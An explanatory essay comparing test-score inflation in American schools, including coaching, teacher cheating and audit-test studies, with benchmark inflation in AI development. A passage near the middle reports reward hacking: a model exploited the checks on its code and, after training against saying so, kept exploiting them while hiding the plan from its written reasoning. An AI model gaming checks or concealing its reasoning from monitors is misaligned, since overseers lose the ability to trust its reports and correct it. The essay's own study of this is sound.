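AI developers reallocate by changing the mixture of their training data. If mathematics goes from 10 to 20 percent of a fixed number of training tokens, the combined share of web text, code and everything else must fall by 10 percentage points. Developers commonly choose a mixture by training small models on several candidates and comparing the results. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes extensive experiments of this kind, in which Alibaba labelled individual pieces of text in detail and used small models to tune the mixture.

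The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models' training data, gives a fuller account in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Its researchers tested candidate sources of mathematical text with short training runs and judged each source partly by its effect on mathematics benchmark scores. They used one group of benchmarks to guide development and set aside another, which included MMLU-Pro, until the end. The second group serves somewhat like an audit test of the developer's choices, but neither group covers the many uses of a model that no benchmark measures.

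Developers say openly that benchmark results guide their training data mixtures, but they seldom report whether anything outside the benchmarks got worse. The New York study reports a result on the equivalent question for schools.

### Alignment

A school aligns its teaching with a test when it rewrites the syllabus to match what the test covers. If the state tests probability in grade 7 but the school has always taught it in grade 8, teaching it a year earlier lets pupils learn it before they are tested on it. Koretz considers alignment another name for reallocation, and by 2015 he had stopped treating it as a separate mechanism.

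Aligning the test with curriculum standards did not prevent score inflation in Kentucky. KIRIS followed the state's own standards, yet Koretz told Education Week (2008) that some of the most serious inflation in the research literature came from there. Close alignment can even increase inflation, because teachers can better predict what will be tested when the test follows a published list of standards.

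The AI counterpart is the training environment, a simulated workplace in which a model attempts a task, uses tools and receives a score. SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, gives a model a real software project and a user's bug report, then runs tests to check whether the model's change fixed the bug. To train DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports and matching fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub and turned them into tasks that a program could grade, with the same parts as a SWE-bench question.

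The resemblance between these environments and the benchmark isn't necessarily a trick, because fixing reported faults is also part of a programmer's job. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 further environments for other kinds of tool use, and reported gains on benchmarks whose tools and settings the model had not encountered in training. This is evidence, from the developer itself, that the training transfers to other benchmarks, but the tasks in those benchmarks are still clearly stated and a program can still check whether the model has succeeded.

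### Coaching

Coaching focuses on a test's incidental features. A teacher might show pupils how to eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice question, or how to set out an answer to earn every point in the scoring guide. According to Koretz, numerous studies have found teachers adapting their lessons to a test's question formats and scoring rules. He considers the research on coaching less developed than the research on reallocation, because few studies looked at the small details that coaches exploit in particular tests.

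Education Next's *Cheating to the Test* cites a survey in two large school districts in which 32 percent of teachers said they let pupils practise on old forms of standardised tests for two weeks or more. The article partly blames state laws that require each test to be published after use. Legislators wanted openness, but the laws also gave teachers a steady supply of practice material.

Koretz has also argued that new teachers increasingly learn to regard test preparation as good teaching, even when it plainly produces bogus gains. He concedes in Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* that this is his least well-supported conclusion. It rests on widely used teacher-training books and complaints from young teachers.

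For language models, the closest equivalent to coaching is mixing questions, answers and instructions into pretraining. Pretraining once consisted mainly of ordinary documents, and a model trained only on these may continue a four-option multiple-choice question by adding a fifth option instead of choosing an answer. Developers used to teach models to follow instructions after pretraining, through fine-tuning, but many now start during pretraining. For Qwen3, Alibaba used its older models to write trillions of tokens of synthetic text, including textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and instructions.

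The Allen Institute's data shows how close this material can come to a benchmark. GSM8K is a collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, divided into a training part and a testing part. In the last stage of OLMo 2's pretraining, the institute included the training part, a much larger body of synthetic problems in the same style, and FLAN, a collection of older language-research datasets that Google researchers had rewritten as instructions. None of this breaks a rule, since GSM8K's creators published the training part for this purpose. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024), however, reports that the company left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the corresponding stage so that the scores would show how well the models generalised.

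Koretz's exception for strange formats applies especially strongly here. If a model knows the capital of Mongolia but answers a multiple-choice question with another question, its score is too low, and a little practice with the format makes the score more accurate. But comparing two models is misleading when only one has had the practice. When researchers gave 56 models the same benchmark-specific fine-tuning, much of the newer models' advantage disappeared.

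### Cheating by teachers

Education Next defines cheating as any action that breaks the rules for giving a test, which includes less blatant acts than changing students' answers. In a 1991 survey in two districts, 23 percent of teachers said that colleagues often gave hints to struggling children, and 20 percent said that colleagues often allowed extra time. In another survey, in North Carolina, 35 percent of teachers said they had broken the rules or knew of someone who had. These teachers reported each practice two to ten times as often for their colleagues as for themselves, so the true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two.

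One principal in the article used the vocabulary section of the state test to choose unusual words, such as "salutations", which he worked into the morning announcements and explained to the whole school. The pupils learned these words, as they would not have from altered answer sheets, but their scores became weaker evidence of whether they knew the words he had not announced.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating in the answer sheets of elementary school classes in Chicago. Their method combines two signs. The first is a jump in a class's scores one year followed by a fall the next, because altered answers raise scores without teaching the pupils anything. The second is an odd pattern of answers. If fifteen pupils whose other answers mostly differ all give the same answers to questions 21 to 27, someone may have filled in those answers for them. Getting hard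 questions right and easy ones wrong is also suspicious.

Unusual score changes and unusual answer patterns can each occur in an honest classroom, so the estimate depends on how often they occur together. Suppose that, out of 1,000 classes, we pick the 50 with the strangest score changes and the 50 with the strangest answer patterns. If the two were unrelated, two or three classes would appear in both groups by chance. If 45 did, about 42 of them would need another explanation. By this kind of reasoning, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. The true rate could be higher because a teacher who changes a few scattered answers, or frowns at a student's wrong answer, leaves no such pattern. The rate of cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

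Chicago then let Jacob and Levitt test the method. *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that the city retested more than 100 classrooms in spring 2002. Scores fell steeply in the classes the method had flagged for likely cheating. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, and so did classes chosen at random. The result supports the method and shows that a large gain is not in itself a sign of fraud. The honest gains may still have been inflated, since pupils coached for this kind of test would also do well on the retest.

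Atlanta's case was larger. It began with a computer analysis of erasures on the 2009 state tests, which counted how often someone had changed a wrong answer to the right one and flagged classes more than three standard deviations above the state average. If such counts followed a bell curve, only about one honest class in 740 would be that far above the average. Investigators appointed by Georgia's governor examined 56 schools and reported in 2011 that they had found cheating in 44. They named 178 teachers and principals, of whom 82 confessed. Some teachers had met at a colleague's house on a weekend to correct the answer sheets. In 2015 a jury convicted eleven former educators of racketeering.

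Koretz calls Atlanta "hardly an isolated occurrence". In 1999, the New York City school district's special investigator reported on a teacher who had her pupils write their answers on scrap paper and corrected them before the pupils filled in the official sheets. He found that the conduct of 12 educators warranted dismissal and recommended disciplinary action against another 40. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Teaching to the test* argues that for three decades complaints about teaching to the test have drawn attention away from educators who cheat on the tests used to judge them.

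The Chicago estimate helps show how much of a rise in scores cheating can explain. If 5 percent of classrooms cheat and each raises its scores by a full SD, the city's average rises by 0.05 SD, only an eighth of a citywide gain of 0.4 SD. The cheating would still do serious harm to the children in those classrooms, some of whom would miss out on extra help. In a district like Atlanta, cheating could account for a much larger share of the gain.

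### Contamination and the question of intent

A developer would be cheating if it knowingly trained a model on a benchmark's test questions and then presented the score as a fair result. Outsiders can rarely establish this, because most developers keep their training data secret and benchmark questions that have spread across the web can end up in that data by accident. Accidental contamination raises scores just as much as deliberate contamination, so contamination alone is weak evidence of fraud.

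According to its paper on R1, DeepSeek removed passages from its training data that shared a run of ten words with a benchmark's questions or reference solutions. In mathematics alone, it removed about six million texts from the pretraining data. It applied the same filter to the later stages of training.

This kind of filter catches copies but misses paraphrases. If a website has changed "Anna has 12 apples" to "Ben owns a dozen pears" and reworded the rest of the problem to match, the two versions might not share any run of ten words. DeepSeek acknowledges this and warns that benchmarks released before 2024 may still be contaminated. Few developers are as open about the problem. The true number of leaks in the mathematical data could be higher than six million because of missed paraphrases, or lower because a ten-word match can be a stock phrase.

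Access to the questions creates a subtler problem. In January 2025 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the FrontierMath benchmark, disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to many of its problems and solutions. OpenAI had announced a record score on it a few weeks earlier. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from OpenAI to check the results. Few states would let a school district pay for the state test and hold the answer key with only a verbal promise as a safeguard, though the disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its agreement.

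### Choosing who takes the test

A school can raise its average by excluding weak pupils' scores. Education Next describes teachers who remind likely low scorers that they may stay at home on the day of the test. In Austin, Texas, in 1999, administrators invalidated low-scoring pupils' results by entering wrong identification numbers on their answer sheets. Some states remove the incentive to encourage absences by recording a zero for every absent pupil.

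A more respectable way to raise scores was to place weak pupils in special education, since many accountability systems used to exempt pupils with disabilities. David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler found that Florida schools became more likely to classify poor and low-achieving pupils as disabled after the state introduced its testing system, and Brian Jacob found that special-education placements also rose in Chicago. In another Florida study, Figlio found that the gap between the suspensions schools gave weak and strong pupils for similar offences grew when the test was near. Some of the children placed in special education may have needed help that schools had previously failed to give them, but it is hard to think of an educational reason for the timing of the suspensions.

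Pass marks also encourage schools to focus on pupils close to passing. If a teacher in a class of 25 lifts five pupils from 57 to 61 and the pass mark is 60, the pass rate rises by 20 percentage points, while the class average rises by only 0.8 points. Helping a pupil from 20 to 45 doesn't change the pass rate at all. Brookings' *The Costs of Misusing Test-Based Accountability in Schools* calls the pupils near the line "bubble students" and lists the practice among the documented responses to test pressure. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that in Chicago, after the city and later the federal government began to judge schools by pass rates, pupils in the middle of the range gained, while the weakest gained little or nothing. The gains in the middle may have been real, but the pass rate misleads people about how widely they were shared.

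An AI developer chooses who takes the test when it tries many versions of a model in private and publishes only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes, and the industry follows the ranking closely. Chatbot Arena let some developers enter unnamed variants before a release and withdraw the ones they did not want to publish. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4.

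Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. If chance alone makes the variants' scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart, with several other models ranked between them. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine, and further votes on the released model would gradually remove the part due to luck.

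The site's operators replied that one developer's decision to submit more variants did not mean they had treated another developer unfairly. That answers a complaint about who may submit models, but a reader who sees one score and doesn't know about the other 26 will still overestimate the model.

The Llama 4 release also showed that a developer can submit one model for ranking and release a different one. Meta publicised second place for an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, but the version the public could download later ranked around 32nd. Meta had mentioned the tuning in its announcement and denied a separate rumour that it had trained on test sets. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.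 LeCun had not led the Llama 4 team, but his is one of very few accounts from inside a large developer.

Developers also do something that resembles teachers' attention to bubble students. *DAPO* (2025), by a team led by ByteDance, describes dropping from each round of reinforcement learning the problems that the model always solves or never solves. The method learns by comparing good attempts at a problem with bad ones, so it learns nothing from a problem when all the attempts are equally good or equally bad. Unlike the school practice, this involves no pass mark, and a problem that is too hard now can return once the model improves, whereas a neglected pupil has no guarantee of getting attention later.

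### When the model exploits the scoring rule

Developers either cause contamination and selective publication or fail to prevent them, but a model can also raise its own score in ways that nobody intended. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the scoring program rewards, and that program only roughly measures what its designers want. If it scores software by whether it passes certain checks, training may favour a model that satisfies the checks without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

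Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that one of the company's models exploited the checks on its code during training on programming tasks. The model often stated its plan to do so in its written reasoning. When the researchers trained it against such statements, in some cases it kept exploiting the checks but stopped writing about it.

A model can inflate its score by exploiting a gap in the scoring rule, much as a pupil might pad essays after noticing that graders reward length. The pupil's teacher has not cheated and may not know about the padding. Similarly, a developer can keep benchmark questions out of its training data, publish every score it obtains and still report an inflated result. Decontamination doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to read what the model did and repair the scoring rule. If it finds the gap and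 publishes the score anyway, it becomes responsible for the inflation.

### School mechanisms and their machine counterparts

| In schools | In AI development | Evidence for the AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching more | More training data | Good: some developers publish totals, though outsiders can rarely check them |
| Working harder | More computation after pretraining | Fair: scattered disclosures, and only a loose parallel |
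| Working more effectively | Better training methods | Good that scores rise; poor at separating better reasoning from practice on similar problems |
| Reallocation | Data mixtures chosen with the help of benchmark results | Good that it happens, from developers' own papers; very little on what untested abilities lose |
| Alignment | Training environments that resemble benchmarks | Good that it happens; some evidence of transfer, mostly to other benchmarks |
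| Coaching | Questions, answers and instructions in pretraining | Good, and best where the developer publishes its data |
| Cheating by educators | Knowingly training on test questions | Poor: suspicions and conflicts of interest, with no inquiry like Atlanta's |
| Accidental exposure to test questions | Unintended contamination | Good that it is common; poor on how much remains after filtering |
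| Choosing which pupils count | Private testing of many variants and publication of the best | Good: Singh and colleagues traced it on a public leaderboard |
| Attention to pupils near the pass mark | Training on problems that the model sometimes solves | Good that it happens, but for a different reason |
| Pupils who exploit a marking rule | Reward hacking | Good that it happens, from developers' own observations; poor on its share of published scores |

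## School gains checked against a second test

Researchers estimate how much of a score gain comes from coaching by comparing the gain with results on a second test, called an audit test. A survey can show that teachers coach their pupils, but not how much the coaching raises scores.

### One district and two tests

Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Lorrie Shepard presented the best-known study of this kind, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, in 1991. They worked in a large, poor urban school district that they had promised not to name. Until spring 1986 the district gave its third graders a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the study. In 1987 it switched to a similar one, Test B. The district published every school's median score, and people there regarded the stakes as high. In 1990, four years after the schools last had reason to prepare students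 for Test C, the researchers gave it to 840 third graders in 36 schools.

The district reported its results as grade equivalents, which express a score as the grade and month in which a typical pupil would earn it. A school year counts as ten months. The district tested in spring, when the median American third grader scored 3.7 (third grade, seventh month), so a third grader with a score of 4.7 was a year ahead. These are the scores of the median school:

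| Test and year | Mathematics | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test C in 1986, its last year in use | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year in use | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Test C in 1990, given by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores dropped by about half a school year when the test changed, and three years later they had fully recovered. Anyone who saw only the district's own figures would have thought the schools were back where they had been in 1986. On Test C, however, they were about four months below their 1986 level. (Pupils in 1990 didn't necessarily know less mathematics than pupils in 1986, who had been preparing for Test C.)

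The gap between the two tests in 1990 was larger than the table suggests. The publisher had set Test C's norms seven years before Test B's, and the older norms were easier to beat. On newer norms, the Test C median falls from 3.83 to 3.7, which is six months below Test B in 1990 and exactly where Test B started in 1987. The two scales don't match perfectly, but at face value none of the three-year gain on Test B carried over to Test C.

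In some schools the gap was much larger than the median. One scored three years and three months lower on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Only five schools did better on Test C, by three months at most. The researchers also compared individual pupils, about 750 of whom took both tests in 1990. In mathematics the median pupil stood at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and at the 51st on Test C.

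The reading results are weaker and less consistent. Reading scores fell by eight months when Test B was introduced and barely recovered. On Test C, the median school was again about four months below its 1986 level, yet on comparable norms it did about equally well on both tests in 1990. This may be because reading scores on Test B had hardly risen, so there was little gain to be inflated. The four-month fall would then be the advantage that schools had built up on Test C by 1986 and lost once they stopped preparing for it. Vocabulary results were between those for the two subjects, with the median pupil at the 48th percentile on Test B and the 35th on Test C.

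A change in the district's population could also have lowered the scores on Test C. Scores tended to fall more in schools where minority enrolment had grown, but the correlation was modest and average minority enrolment had hardly changed, so changes in enrolment can't account for the overall decline.

### Ruling out memorised questions and bored pupils

The gap might have a simpler explanation. Teachers might have taught the actual questions on Test B, or pupils might not have tried on a test that didn't count. The researchers checked both by giving about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same type, a few weeks after the official test. Memorised questions and lack of effort would each have lowered scores on the parallel form, while recent practice would have raised them.

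Scores on the two forms were nearly the same. The median pupil was at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both. In reading the parallel form came out two percentile points lower, and in vocabulary two points higher. The three influences could have cancelled out, but boredom could explain a 16-point gap on Test C only if sitting Test B once before had raised the parallel-form scores by about as much, which is hard to believe. A better reason for caution is that these pupils were few and somewhat stronger than the rest of the sample.

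Other pupils took a test that the researchers had written to match the content of Test B but not its format. It included open-ended questions, and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. These questions are harder for everybody, so the researchers first gave both tests in two other districts, one with low stakes and one with high stakes attached to a different test, to find which score on the new test corresponded to which score on Test B. (If pupils elsewhere who get 30 questions right on Test B typically get 22 right on the new test, 22 counts as equal to 30.) After this adjustment, pupils in the original district scored 15 percentile points and seven months lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B, and seven points and three months lower in reading.

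Pupils could answer new questions well when the questions looked like those on Test B, but did worse when the same content came in another form. This suggests that they had prepared for a particular kind of test rather than memorised particular questions, although the comparison can't separate practice with formats from practice with the way Test B usually presented each topic.

Checking an AI benchmark with new questions in the same format is equivalent to giving pupils the parallel form. This district would have passed such a check even though its scores overstated its pupils' knowledge of mathematics by more than half a school year.

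### Kentucky and Maine

The 1991 study covered one grade in one anonymous district. Kentucky allowed a public check of the same idea after it introduced its state test, KIRIS, in 1992. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether the gains on KIRIS were real. The clearest discrepancy was in fourth-grade reading. Koretz told Education Week that "the gains in the state test were bogus," because scores rose sharply on it between 1992 and 1994 while slipping slightly on NAEP.

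Mathematics scores rose much more on KIRIS, the state test, than on NAEP. Lee, McIntire and Coladarci (2004), in *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance*, give the percentage of pupils who reached the "proficient" level on each test. Between 1992 and 1996, the percentage of fourth graders at that level rose from 5 to 14 on KIRIS and from 13 to 16 on NAEP. For eighth graders, it rose from 13 to 28 on KIRIS and from 14 to 16 on NAEP. If scores follow a bell curve whose spread stays the same, these percentages imply gains in each grade of about 0.55 SD on KIRIS and roughly 0.1 SD on NAEP.

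Some of the gain on KIRIS may reflect pupils getting used to an unfamiliar test, and the fourth-grade figures fit that explanation quite well. The two tests set their proficiency standards at similar levels, and the state figure started far below NAEP's but had nearly reached it by 1996. The eighth-grade figures don't fit, because the two tests agreed almost exactly in 1992, and by 1996 the state test put nearly twice as many pupils at the proficient level as NAEP did.

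Maine's state test carried lower stakes than Kentucky's. Lee and colleagues found that Maine's fourth graders gained 0.39 SD in mathematics on the state test between 1992 and 1996 but only 0.03 SD on NAEP. Eighth graders gained 0.34 SD on the state test and 0.16 SD on NAEP. So a large gap between gains on the two tests can arise without Kentucky's system of rewards.

Maine dropped multiple-choice questions in 1995 and held the average score constant that year. In 1996 the fourth-grade average rose from 285 to 330, which was 45 of the 60 points gained since 1992. Schools may have adapted to the new format within a year, or the state may have failed to put the old and new tests on the same scale. Lee and colleagues wanted to check the scale by linking the 1992 and 1996 tests directly, but the tests had no questions in common.

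### Texas and the two RAND studies

The argument over Texas reached a much larger audience. Scores on the state's test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), rose so fast in the 1990s that people called it a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and its results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. Two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate, four researchers at the RAND Corporation questioned these gains.

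Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared gains on the state's own test, TAAS, with its gains on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998, white pupils gained 0.31 SD on TAAS and 0.13 SD on NAEP. Pupils of colour gained up to 0.49 SD on TAAS and 0.15 SD on NAEP. The country as a whole improved by about as much on NAEP over those years, so Texas's NAEP gains in reading were not unusual. Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception, with NAEP gains in Texas of 0.25 to 0.43 SD, depending on the group. These were well above the national gains but well below the gains on TAAS.

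The gap between black and white pupils also differed between the two tests. In 1998 the average white fourth grader scored one SD above the average black fourth grader in reading on NAEP, and this gap had widened slightly since 1994. On TAAS the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast. Teachers in low-scoring schools reported more test preparation, which could have narrowed the gap on TAAS but not on NAEP. But TAAS was also easy enough for some pupils to get nearly everything right, and the gap would look smaller because those pupils had no room to improve.

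In an earlier project by Klein and colleagues, about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools took three other tests a few weeks after TAAS. Schools that did well on one of the three tended to do well on the other two, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. (A correlation of 1 means that a school's result on one test perfectly predicts its result on the other, and 0 means that it doesn't predict it at all.) Oddly, the correlations between those tests and TAAS were close to zero. The share of poor pupils, which normally predicts a school's scores quite well, did not predict TAAS scores either.

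Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* gives a good reason to discount this finding from the 20 schools. Poverty and TAAS scores had the usual strong relationship across all Texas schools, so the 20 schools were unusual. Klein and colleagues had also warned against generalising from them.

The RAND study also seemed to contradict one that David Grissmer and other RAND researchers had published a few months earlier. Grissmer's team ranked 44 states by their average yearly gains on NAEP between 1990 and 1996. According to Education Week (2000), Texas came second, gaining 2.01 percentile points a year. Education Next attributes the contradiction to method. Grissmer's team used all seven NAEP tests from those years and adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein's team used fewer tests, included the 1998 results and didn't adjust for background.

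Much of the conflict disappears once the gains are on the same scale. Near the middle of the distribution, two percentile points are worth about 0.05 SD, so Grissmer's figure implies about 0.2 SD over four years, which is within the range of NAEP gains that Klein's team reported for fourth graders. The two studies disagree about how Texas compared with other states, but Grissmer's result doesn't support gains as large as those on the TAAS, which exceeded 0.2 SD for every group Klein's team gave a figure for. Texas could have improved faster than most states and still have reported about twice its real improvement. Kentucky, whose scores were badly inflated, also ranked in Grissmer's top ten, so a state can make real progress even when its scores overstate it.

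### Estimates from many states

Kentucky and Texas attracted researchers because their gains looked suspicious, so they are poor evidence of what is typical. Two studies published in 2007 covered more states. Andrew Ho found that in 26 states between 2003 and 2005, scores on state tests rose by an average of 0.08 SD more than scores on NAEP. Brian Jacob found the same difference over two-year periods in four states in the 1990s.

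*Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) has since extended the comparison to 2024. It uses reading and mathematics scores from grades 4 and 8, and excludes any period in which a state changed its test or its passing standards. That left 628 pairs of two-year changes, not counting the pandemic years. State scores rose by an average of 0.060 SD per two years, while NAEP scores rose by 0.014 SD. In the results since 2015, state scores rose by 0.041 SD while NAEP scores fell by 0.008 SD.

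A difference of 0.05 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, too little to notice in a classroom. But at this rate, the scores of a state that kept the same test for ten years would end up about 0.25 SD above its NAEP trend. Klein and colleagues give almost the same figure for how much small classes in Tennessee helped third-grade readers.

The difference is roughly half of what Ho and Jacob found. Inflation may have declined, or the earlier studies may have covered years when it was unusually high. Researchers expect inflation to be fastest in the first years of a testing programme, and 2003 to 2005 were early years of No Child Left Behind. The difference has also varied a lot. There was none from 2011 to 2013, and from 2019 to 2022 state scores fell slightly further than NAEP scores.

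Reardon and colleagues also asked whether the states that improved most on their own tests improved most on NAEP. This is hard to answer because NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, so sampling luck has a large effect on a two-year change. They estimate that since 2015, only 38 percent of the variation among states' NAEP changes has reflected real differences between the states.

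After correcting for this noise, Reardon and colleagues estimated the correlation between state and NAEP trends at 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015. These figures assume that state scores contain almost no error, since nearly every pupil takes the test. But the repeated questions that link each year's test to the last can introduce error. If pupils happen to improve more on these questions than on the rest, the whole state's scores shift upwards. Testing more pupils doesn't reduce this linking error, and the researchers found no state that reported its size.

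Its effect on the correlation can be worked out. The correlation is the covariance of the two trends divided by the square root of the product of their variances. For the period since 2015 this gives

0.00168 / √(0.00101 × 0.00746) = 0.61

Suppose linking error accounts for 0.004 of the variance in state trends, the top of the range that Reardon and colleagues consider plausible. The true variance of the trends then drops to about 0.0037, and the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.87. A correlation of 0.87 would mean that the state tests put the states in much the same order as NAEP does, whereas 0.61 would mean that NAEP confirms some states' progress much more than others'. The states haven't published the size of their linking error, which is needed to tell which correlation is closer to the truth.

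The size of the linking error barely affects the average difference of 0.05 SD or the best way to predict NAEP results from state scores. If a state gains 0.1 SD more than average on its own test, the best prediction is that it will gain only about 0.02 SD more than average on NAEP. With this discount, state scores estimate a state's true NAEP trend with a typical error of 0.025 SD, compared with 0.046 SD for NAEP's own measured change. An inflated test can therefore still be informative if we know how much to discount it.

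### Stakes, security or content?

Phelps disputes the usual interpretation of these studies. In *Source of Lake Wobegon* he describes the evidence that high stakes inflate scores as "less than abundant", and objects that the 1991 study took place in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. He thinks lax security better explains the early cases, because schools reused questions for years and teachers gave the tests to their own pupils unsupervised. According to Nonpartisan Education Review, later studies in this tradition also didn't control for how schools administered the tests or for what the tests covered.

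The complaint about secrecy is fair, since nobody can repeat a study of an unknown district. But secrecy was a condition of access, and another district withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared being identified. The complaint matters less now than it did in 1991, because the comparisons for Kentucky, Texas and the country as a whole use named tests and mostly public data.

Lax security doesn't explain the 1991 results well. If teachers had leaked the questions on Test B or corrected the answer sheets, their pupils should have done worse when researchers gave them new questions a few weeks later, but they didn't. Something worse than coaching may have happened in a few schools, such as the one whose median third grader scored at an eighth-grade level (8.4) on Test B, but a few such schools barely affect the overall median. Texas published its questions after each test and wrote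 new ones for the next year, so teachers could not simply reuse old questions. But they gave TAAS to their own pupils, so the Texas comparison can't rule out help during the test.

Differences in content between the tests are a more serious problem for the Texas findings than for the others. Education Next finds it unsurprising that pupils improved more on a test that followed their state's curriculum than on a general one. Klein and colleagues anticipated this objection and asked how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country, but they hadn't compared the two tests' content in detail. Kentucky had modelled its mathematics test on NAEP's framework, so differences in content are a less likely explanation there. The 1991 study used its own test, matched in content to Test B, and still found a gap of 15 percentile points.

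Phelps's argument about the stakes themselves is stronger. None of these studies compared similar schools that differed only in what depended on the test. NAEP differs from a state test in its stakes, its questions, who gives it and how many pupils take it, so a gap between their results can't be attributed to stakes alone. Maine's large gap also suggests that other factors matter.

However, lax security and pressure can together explain inflated scores. An unlocked cupboard full of test papers gives a teacher the opportunity to inflate scores, but the teacher still needs a reason to do it. Phelps and Koretz disagree partly over what counts as "stakes", since Koretz includes any strong pressure to raise scores, even without formal rewards or penalties. Results from the 1991 parallel form suggest that securing the test would not be enough to prevent inflated scores.

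### What an audit test can detect

A smaller gain on the audit test does not prove that all of the difference is inflation. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, note that even a meaningful gain may carry over only partly, because the two tests support somewhat different conclusions. If a state starts teaching probability earlier, its pupils may really get better at it, but NAEP will give that improvement less weight if it has fewer questions on probability. Koretz and Hamilton therefore consider the comparison useful only when the disparity is very large. Kentucky's mathematics gains meet that standard, since they were at least four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. The recent national average of 0.05 SD per two years does not obviously meet it, even though it has been fairly persistent.

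An audit test can also fail to reveal score inflation that affects both tests. NAEP includes multiple-choice questions, so a pupil who has learned to eliminate wrong options will do better on both NAEP and a multiple-choice state test, and the gain will look like real improvement. More of the effect of coaching will go undetected if the audit closely resembles the original test.

Pupils may not try very hard on NAEP because its stakes are low, but if they are equally indifferent every year, as Klein and colleagues assume, this lowers their scores without affecting the trend. A change in who takes the test is a bigger problem. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded a growing share of disabled pupils while the nation excluded fewer, which would have inflated even the state's modest NAEP gains. A similar dispute arose over Kentucky's 1998 NAEP reading scores. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP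 Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher settled on the original figure after looking at how pupils similar to the excluded ones had done on the state's own test.

In 1999 the Texas education agency gave a national commercial test to a sample of pupils, who scored slightly above the national average in most subjects. But each school chose which classes would take part, and the agency didn't report how those pupils had done on TAAS. Random selection and a published TAAS average would have made the results a much more useful check, at little extra cost.

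Even a well-run audit measures only the size of the discrepancy. Reallocation, coaching and altered answer sheets can all produce the same gap between two averages. Koretz and Hamilton recommend identifying which specific parts of pupils' performance improved and comparing them with the conclusions people draw from the scores, a method that is more sensitive but more difficult.

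## AI benchmark gains checked against fresh questions

The AI counterpart of an audit test is a set of questions that could not have been in a model's training data. Researchers write new questions to match an old benchmark, collect questions that appeared after the model's training data ends, or keep a set of questions private. They can give a model the old and new tests on the same day without boredom affecting the results, so these audits are much easier to run than a school audit that needs 840 third graders.

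School researchers compared gains in scores, so it hardly mattered if NAEP was the harder test, as long as its difficulty stayed the same. AI researchers usually take a single model instead and subtract its score on the new questions from its score on the old ones. If the new questions are harder, a gap appears even when nothing has inflated the old score.

Testing many models helps separate inflated benchmark scores from the effect of harder new questions. Suppose nine models each score 12 points lower on the new questions and a tenth scores 40 points lower. Harder questions could account for 12 points, but the tenth model's other 28 need a different explanation. This method misses any inflation that all ten models share.

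### Two early audits

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, and for most of the 2010s it was the main benchmark for image recognition. Researchers spent years tuning their models to the same test photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and three colleagues, tested models on new photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

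But the order of the models hardly changed. A model that was one point better than another on the old photographs was, on average, slightly more than one point better on the new ones. If tuning had inflated the scores, the later and better models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they chose photographs that human annotators agreed on more readily, most of the drop disappeared. So nearly all the progress on ImageNet carried over to new photographs of the same kind.

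Results for language models were less uniform. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new word problems written by people. They matched the problems to the GSM8K benchmark in number of steps, size of answers and how often people solved them. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on the new problems, and the largest drop was 8 percentage points. Scores for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hardly dropped.

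Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops in score on the new problems, which suggests that they had memorised some of GSM8K. The relationship was only moderate, though, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems.

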